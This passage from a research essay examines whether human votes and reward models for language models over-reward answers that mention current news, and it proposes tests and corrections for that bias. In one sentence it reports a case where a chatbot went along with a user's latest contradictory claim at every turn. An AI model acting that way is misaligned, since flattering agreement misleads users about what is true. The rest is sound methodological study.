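The small loss for BBC headlines is surprising, because we would expect news to go out of date faster than jokes. The loss may be small partly because the team compared each most-read headline with other BBC headlines from the same day, so the model couldn't gain from learning that some days or years had busier news than others. They matched jokes on length, format and topic, and describe no matching by day for jokes or press releases.

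Matching by day can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't remove the effect of that day's news. On the day a bank fails, a headline about the bank keeps any advantage the failure gives it over a headline about gardening. If the model had relied heavily on such advantages, it should have done noticeably worse once the events were over.

The test was also fairly easy. About nine-tenths of the later BBC headlines date from 2023, the first year after the retrained model's data ended, and some news stories last longer than a year. Llama-3.1 had also been trained on web text from as late as December 2023 before the team trained it on any headlines. It could have learned from that text which people and events were prominent in 2023, even without that year's most-read lists.

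A model can also learn to favour news in general, a preference that wouldn't go out of date. The team found that headlines offering a curiosity or an explainer were less common on the most-read list than off it, with an AUC of 0.37 (0.5 would mean they were equally common in both groups). BBC readers therefore seem to choose ordinary news over features. A model that learned this would favour topical headlines every year, so the holdout test would show no ageing.

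Even that preference may partly reflect exposure, since a headline's position on the BBC's site affects how many people click on it. The team hasn't yet corrected the full model for spurious features on this task.

Ageing doesn't prove that a model has learned topicality either. The press-release model trained on earlier years had 1,550 examples, while the usual model had 1,969. The team estimates that this difference could lower AUC by a few hundredths, which might be most of the 0.066. News outlets may also have changed what they cover for reasons unrelated to any event. For jokes, familiarity is another possible cause. A joke's similarity to ones already in circulation is among the strongest spurious features on that task, and a joke that was fresh in 2017 may be well known by 2019.

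Models that used only scores on written criteria, such as whether a joke has a surprising ending, aged less. On press releases, the version fitted to earlier years did slightly better on the later texts than the one fitted to all years. The full model therefore probably relied on outdated features that the criteria don't cover, which could include the names of people and events as well as style. However, the team had used texts from all years to write the criteria, which gave these models an advantage.

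The holdout is indirect evidence of news effects, because it measures accuracy lost over time from every cause. A more informative test would be whether accuracy fell mainly on subjects that had left the news.

### Features that predict approval

Another approach is to list the features that a dataset rewards and check whether any concern current events. Spangher and colleagues used several automatic methods to find such features. In one, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal representation of a text into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features that best predicted the label, then had a language model describe what the texts with each feature had in common. In another, they gave a language model labeled examples and had it propose criteria that would predict the labels.

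The team also had language models and human annotators read texts for which the written criteria gave the wrong result and describe what the criteria had left out. They turned 89 of these descriptions into measurements, 47 of which passed a check of samples by hand.

A few features do concern events. About 20% of press releases responded to an event such as a verdict, a lawsuit or a crash, and news outlets were more likely to cover these (AUC 0.59). Editors made those choices, so this isn't evidence about crowds. A company's response to a crash may also well deserve more coverage than a product launch.

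The closest match to topicality comes from a comparison of research papers in the top and bottom quarters for citations within the same conference and year. Use of "currently fashionable" vocabulary was among the strongest spurious predictors of which group a paper belonged to. Residualizing on that feature and 56 others reduced the full model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.77, though about a quarter of the drop was estimation noise.

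This suggests that a model trained on citations can learn to favour fashionable subjects, much as citations favoured COVID-19 papers during the pandemic. But a language model rated how fashionable each abstract was from its text alone, and it may have given high scores to subjects that became popular only after the paper appeared. The scores would then partly reflect the citations they are used to predict.

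These methods examine one text at a time, so they can't detect the effect of topicality, which depends on the date as well as the text. They can show that a dataset rewards mentions of lawsuits, but not that it rewards mentions of whichever lawsuit was in the news that week.

The team had the same problem with originality. Several of the proposed descriptions compared a text with others, such as whether many people had already submitted the same pun. None of these worked as a criterion for judging single texts. When a language model judged whether jokes were low-effort or overused, it labeled 99% of them that way. To do better, it would need to see the other jokes, just as it would need to see that day's news to judge topicality.

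### Predicting Reddit scores with the date

Most reward models don't receive the date. *ValueScope*, by Park and colleagues, provides a comparison for judging how much a date would help them predict votes. They trained a separate model for each of 13 Reddit forums, using comments from 2019 to 2023, and tested how often each model identified the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen comments.

With only the text of the comments, the models averaged 61.7% accuracy. Adding the title of the post raised this to 66.1%, and adding the time as well raised it to 73.9%. Adding the author's name made little difference (73.5%). The time helped more than the title did, so it contains a good deal of information about votes that the models can't get from the text.

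That information may have nothing to do with the news. Because the pairs were random, the two comments could come from different posts and years. The time could help by showing that one comment appeared at a busier hour or after the forum had grown. These effects would mostly cancel between comments made under the same post at about the same time.

The results for individual forums also give little support to a news effect.

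| Subject | Forums | Average gain from adding the time (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 11.1 |
| Science | 3 | 7.8 |
| Politics | 3 | 7.7 |
| Finance | 4 | 5.5 |

The largest gain from including the time was 14.5 points, on r/askwomen. If the time helped mainly by identifying what was in the news, we would expect the largest gains in politics and finance. The result doesn't rule out a news effect, because a date alone contains no information about what happened that day. The model would have to learn that from other comments and votes in its training data, and a story that lasted a few days might leave too few examples.

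Park and colleagues also used their models to estimate how strongly each forum rewarded certain kinds of comments over time. On r/democrats and r/republican, the estimates for humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the US presidential election of November 2020, then declined until 2023. The election had less effect on r/libertarian.

Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a political event changed what a vote-trained model rewards, but the evidence is still fairly weak. Each estimate covers six months, and the second half of 2020 also fell during the pandemic. The estimates are averages of the model's predicted scores, so a general rise in voting during the campaign could have raised them for both humour and supportiveness. Both qualities are also matters of tone, so the result would point to a change in standards rather than a preference for comments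 about the election.

The team built the models from DialogRPT, which had been trained with votes on Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012. Further training probably replaced much of what DialogRPT had learned, but old votes can influence a much newer model when it is built from an existing one.

### Fresh dates and AI judges

AI judges often label preference data. If these judges favour recent material, a reward model trained on their labels could learn the same preference without any human votes for it.

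In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added false publication dates to passages from a standard collection for testing search engines. They first asked a language model which of two undated passages was more relevant to a query, using pairs that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1 January 1980 and the other 1 January 2025, changed nothing else, and asked again.

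The smaller of two Llama 3 models reversed 25.2% of its choices, and the larger reversed 21.0%. The smaller of two Qwen 2.5 models reversed 12.1%, and the larger reversed 8.9%. All four models reversed their choices least often when both passages were irrelevant to the query.

Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with recency, because adding any text could change a model's choice between two almost equally good passages. The experiment never gave both passages the same date, so it can't show how often this happened. It always gave the older date to the passage the model had first chosen, so every reversal favoured the passage with the newer date.

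A second experiment has a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, rank 100 passages for each query. They then dated the first-place passage 1926, the next 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. But the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of those passages would have raised the average, even if the models had ignored the dates.

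A preference for recent dates may still best explain many of the reversals in the first experiment, and that preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone asking about tax rules should prefer a page from 2025 to one from 1980. The human assessors had rated the passages without these dates, so their ratings don't show whether the passages would have been equally useful with them.

A passage can also be recent without being about a current event, and Fang and colleagues didn't vary whether it was. They suggest that the models may have learned the preference from pretraining text, before any training on human feedback, but they leave the cause open. Comparing each model before and after preference training would help show whether human votes contributed.

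This is the least direct of these findings on whether reward models learn topicality from crowds. It matters more to developers who use AI judges to compare answers that cite dated sources.

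## Testing for an event effect and correcting it

Anyone with dated votes and the text of the answers could test whether news changes which answers win. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would require little more than the before-and-after design that survey researchers use to study the effects of unexpected events.

### A test with dated votes

1. Choose the events from an outside list, such as a register of bank failures, before looking at any votes.
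2. Use news coverage to set the event window. The "after" period starts when coverage has returned to about its earlier level.
3. Find pairs in which only one answer discusses the event's subject. Mark the subject (bank failures) and not the name of the failed bank, which no answer could have mentioned beforehand. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which ones won.
4. Find comparison pairs in which only one answer discusses a subject that stayed out of the news, such as pension fees. Match them on the models, the type of question and the length of the answers.
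5. Calculate how often the marked answers won before, during and after the event.
6. Repeat the calculation at dates with no event.

The estimate is a difference in differences, where W is the share of comparisons that the marked answers won:

event effect = (W_topical, during − W_topical, before) − (W_comparison, during − W_comparison, before)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Share of comparisons won | Before | During | After |
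|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that discuss bank failures | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Answers that state the limit on deposit insurance | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| Comparison answers about pension fees | 50% | 52% | 51% |

Answers that discuss bank failures gained 10 points during the event and the comparison answers gained 2, so the estimated effect is 8 points.

This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if no bank had failed. It would be wrong if a company released a better model with web search that week, because its answers would both discuss the failure and win more often. Using only pairs of unchanged models avoids that problem. The failure may also change what people ask, so the analyst should compare questions that people asked in nearly the same words in every period.

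Win rates can be misleading when the groups start from different levels. Adding 0.33 to an answer's score raises its win rate from 50% to 58%, but only from 80% to 85%. In that case, it is better to convert the win rates to Bradley–Terry score gaps before subtracting. The difference estimates *b*, the bonus for mentioning the event, multiplied by the rise in news salience.

The quiet dates show how large an "effect" can appear by chance. If the analyst tries 99 of them and two give an estimate of at least 8 points, the p-value is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 3%. This is safer than a standard formula, which gave too many false positives on the Arena votes.

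Using several events also guards against features that only seem to matter because of when the data was collected. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier automated methods had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" identified Republican speakers, but the phrase was linked to the majority party, and the pattern reversed in other sessions. Sengupta and colleagues also divide the significance threshold by the number of versions of a hypothesis they try. With this correction, an analyst who tests ten features of answers at a 5% threshold would require a p-value below 0.5% for each.

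### How many votes the test needs

Suppose an analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55%, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of independent comparisons needed in each period is

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Here 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the win rate is near 50%, and 0.05 is the size of the rise. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 2-point rise would take 9,800 comparisons per period. The difference in differences subtracts one noisy change from another, so it needs twice as many comparisons in each of its four groups, or about 3,140 for a 5-point effect.

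Few datasets have that many on one subject. Suppose one Arena vote in 100 concerns banks, and in a tenth of those, only one of the two answers discusses bank failures. At the August 2024 rate of about 7,500 votes a day, the site would collect about 50 useful comparisons in a week.

A larger site wouldn't solve the problem, because votes from the same week aren't independent. The voters have seen the same news and use the same version of the site. Some of them are also the same people: Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes they studied. A standard formula converts n votes from one week into an equivalent number of independent votes:

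n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in votes that comes from influences common to the whole week. If ρ is 0.01, the true win rate typically moves about 5 points from week to week even without a major event. The 1,570 votes from one event week are then worth only 94 independent votes, and a million votes would be worth 100. But 100 votes from each of 32 event weeks are worth about 1,600.

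Chen and colleagues found that, in real data, allowing for these weekly influences reduced precision as much as discarding about 85% of the votes would have. An analyst should therefore look for more events before looking for more votes, and count two stories from the same week as one event.

### A spike or a lasting change

In the invented table, answers that discuss bank failures and answers that state the insurance limit each gain 8 points on the comparison answers during the event. In later votes, answers that discuss bank failures lose this advantage, while answers that state the limit keep 7 of their 8 points. A developer who wants to remove only the temporary bonus therefore has to wait for votes cast after the story has faded.

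Statistical methods can look for lasting changes without a list of events. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) sorts items into groups of similar rank and searches for dates when the groups changed. It penalises each change, which helps it pick out long-term ones. A brief spike counts as two changes, one up and one down, so a method like this is less likely to mistake it for a new preference.

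People also reverse their choices when nothing has happened. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in every session. Participants changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often on difficult pairs. Keswani and colleagues argue that giving recent choices more weight could work when people genuinely change their minds, while random changes require methods that tolerate noise. However, we can't tell from the choices alone why someone changed their answer.

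News fits neither category well. Its effect may be temporary, but unlike random reversals, it doesn't cancel out across voters, so a method designed for noise won't remove it.

### Testing the reward model

A spike in the votes may not carry over to a reward model trained on them. To check, a developer could train one model on all the votes and another on a copy in which the event window's votes are replaced by the same number from quiet weeks on the same subjects. Both models would then score a set of saved answers with and without a sentence about the event. If adding the sentence raises scores more in the model trained on the event votes, that model has learned the preference for mentioning the event.

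The developer should also replace the votes from several ordinary weeks in the same way, because two reward models can differ for reasons unrelated to the news. This experiment would fill the main gap in the evidence, and it needs no new votes if the dataset is large enough.

### Giving recent votes more weight

An obvious remedy for outdated preferences is to discount old votes. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an answer's score from how much more likely the model is to write it than the starting model was. In the new version, non-stationary DPO, the scores can change over time:

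P(A preferred to B at time t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The method estimates only the current scores, at time T. It multiplies the loss for each pair by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the vote and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a vote from the latest time step gets full weight, one from 14 steps earlier gets about half, and one from 99 steps earlier gets 0.6%.

Son and colleagues tested this on preferences they changed artificially. In some tests, one reward model labelled the pairs up to a certain date and another labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and the two models often disagreed, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. In another test, preferences on opinion questions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO was more than 60% accurate on the final preferences,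 compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. When preferences didn't change, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

They also proved an upper bound on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one, assuming a simplified class of models and a known limit on how much preferences drift in total. Halving this bound takes about 16 times as many votes, compared with four times as many for standard methods that assume fixed preferences.

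In all these tests, the new preference still held when the model was evaluated. A news spike soon ends, and discounting can make its effect worse. In the earlier worked example, answer A mentions the event and wins 40% of comparisons in quiet weeks and 60% in news weeks, although B is better by 0.4. Suppose the data covers 100 time steps and the event is in the news for the last five.

| Votes in each news step | Weighting | Share of weight on news votes | A's weighted win rate | Bonus A keeps |
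|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as usual | Equal | 5% | 41% | 0.04 |
| Same as usual | γ = 0.95 | 23% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Five times as many | Equal | 21% | 44% | 0.17 |
| Five times as many | γ = 0.95 | 60% | 52% | 0.48 |

Discounting more than quadruples the bonus when voting is steady, and it puts A ahead of the better answer when the event also attracts more votes.

The same method would give an old spike very little weight, only 0.2% if the news had filled the first five steps with the usual number of votes. The outcome depends heavily on when the developer stops collecting votes. The developer could wait until a big story has faded, or centre the weights on a quiet week. Son and colleagues point out that their method could target an earlier date by discounting votes on both sides of it. Either choice gives up some of the freshness that made discounting attractive.

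### Forgetting more selectively

Discounting also discards what was learned about preferences that haven't changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) observe in *PEARL* that a user who starts to want more detailed answers still cares about accuracy. Their system chooses among answers from several language models and predicts how the user will rate its choice. When the gap between the predicted and actual ratings is unusually large, the system raises its uncertainty estimates for the features involved and leaves the others unchanged.

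In a test on PRISM's ratings, with some users' preferences artificially reversed, the method scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount or drop old data. But it needs a steady supply of new ratings, so it suits a live service better than a fixed dataset.

The system can respond to a change after a single interaction. This is a disadvantage if the change is short-lived, because the system would adapt to the news and then have to adapt back. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a user switched between being vegan and eating meat at every turn, and the chatbot went along with the latest claim each time.

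*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving a model examples of current preferences so it can infer how to score answers without retraining. A developer could choose examples from a month without major news events, but the method can't identify those months.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it removes | What it misses or costs |
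|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on time | Raters judged both answers amid the same news | Changes that affect both answers equally | Keeps any bonus for mentioning the event; loses votes that have no match |
| Giving the model the date and fixing it at scoring | The data includes quiet-week votes on the same subjects | The bonus, if the model learns how it varies | Needs many events; the model may ignore the date |
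| Residualizing | The chosen features capture the effect of news and not quality | Whatever those features predict | Also removes quality that varies with them |
| Reference items | News affects the reference items and other items alike | Changes shared with the reference items | Uses up votes; misses subjects with no reference item |
| Re-rating after a delay | Readers' purposes and the content's usefulness haven't changed | The part of a rating that fades with attention | Slow and expensive; many raters drop out |

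Matching ratings on time is the easiest correction. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) applies it to scores people give an AI agent's behaviour in real time. Because raters' standards drift, it compares only scores from the same short window and treats differences below 5% of the scale as ties. Votes on two answers shown side by side are already matched on time.

Matching leaves the bonus for mentioning the event in place, but giving the model the date could remove it. In the worked example, A's score would be 1.8 at the height of the coverage and 1.0 in a quiet week, and the developer would always use the quiet-week score. The amount of coverage the subject was getting would probably work better than the date, because each date occurs only once, while a model can learn the effect of heavy coverage from many events. Son and colleagues found that adding the time step to the prompt did little to help ordinary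 DPO, but their test date came just after the last training date, which may have made the time step hard to use.

To residualize, the developer would also need a feature that marks texts discussing a subject while it is in the news, since the posting times that Spangher and colleagues used aren't enough. But if experts write better answers about banks during a crisis, subtracting that feature's effect would penalise those answers too.

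Chen and colleagues measured drift with frozen models, but those models still received new questions. They also suggest saving complete questions and answers and showing them again. These reference items can be more exact because the questions stay the same too. To detect a topical bonus, some of the saved pairs would need one answer that discusses the subject in the news and one that doesn't. Nobody knows which subject will be in the news next, so a site would need to save pairs on many subjects in advance.

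Re-rating after a delay most closely matches the definition of over-reward, but existing studies show that it is hard to do. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation and then rate it again when a related email arrived. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045), but this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five qualities tested.

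The reasons ratings change matter as much as the number of changes. One participant relied on a chatbot when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. A lower rating in such a case reflects better information, not fading attention. In a study of news, raters would therefore have to re-rate non-topical answers after the same delay as topical ones, and that delay would have to be much longer than two days. Participants would also drop out. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

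For new data, showing saved pairs again on different dates seems best, because the text stays the same while the news changes. The same people don't have to return, but the results could be affected if different people vote. For existing data, the only options are matching, adding a measure of news coverage, or residualizing.

### When a correction removes too much

Suppose that in the week of a bank failure someone asks, "Is my money safe?" Answer A explains what the failure means for depositors, and answer B gives only general advice. B is worth 1.4, and A would be worth 1.0 without its discussion of the failure. That week, the discussion is worth 0.5 to the person asking, but voters give it a bonus of 0.8.

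| | A | B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' valuation | 1.8 | 1.4 | A |
| Value to the person asking that week | 1.5 | 1.4 | A |
| Score after removing the whole bonus | 1.0 | 1.4 | B |

The voters overestimate A but still choose the better answer. The correction removes 0.5 of real usefulness along with the 0.3 of over-reward, so the person gets the worse answer. The corrected scores would be right a year later, when the discussion of the failure is no longer useful.

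The votes contain only the total of 0.8, so a developer can't tell from them how to divide it. The developer could ask separate reviewers whether each question needs current information, and remove the bonus only where it doesn't, such as when an answer about compound interest mentions the failed bank. For questions that need current information, the developer could reward answers for being accurate and up to date on the day someone asks, without relying on old votes. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about rising standards. They say a measure of current satisfaction should reflect changes in users' needs, and recommend reporting it alongside a measure with a fixed standard.

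### What a dataset must record

These tests and corrections are possible only if the dataset includes:

- the time of each vote, as well as when each answer was written
- the full text of the question and both answers
- the exact version of each model, and whether it could search the web
- every outcome, including ties and "both are bad"
- a pseudonymous identifier for each voter
- changes to the voting page and to the way the site chooses which answers to show
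- for forum posts, how many people saw each item and when

Each public dataset lacks something important. Arena's large log has no text, its earlier release has text but covers only about two months, and SHP has no dates for its votes.

Keeping all of this together creates a privacy risk, because the text of a conversation can identify the person who wrote it. A site can reduce the risk by storing the day of each vote instead of the exact second, which is precise enough for most news events. Analysts can't recover a vote's date if the site didn't save it, but they can add coverage from news archives years later, so the site doesn't need to record the news.
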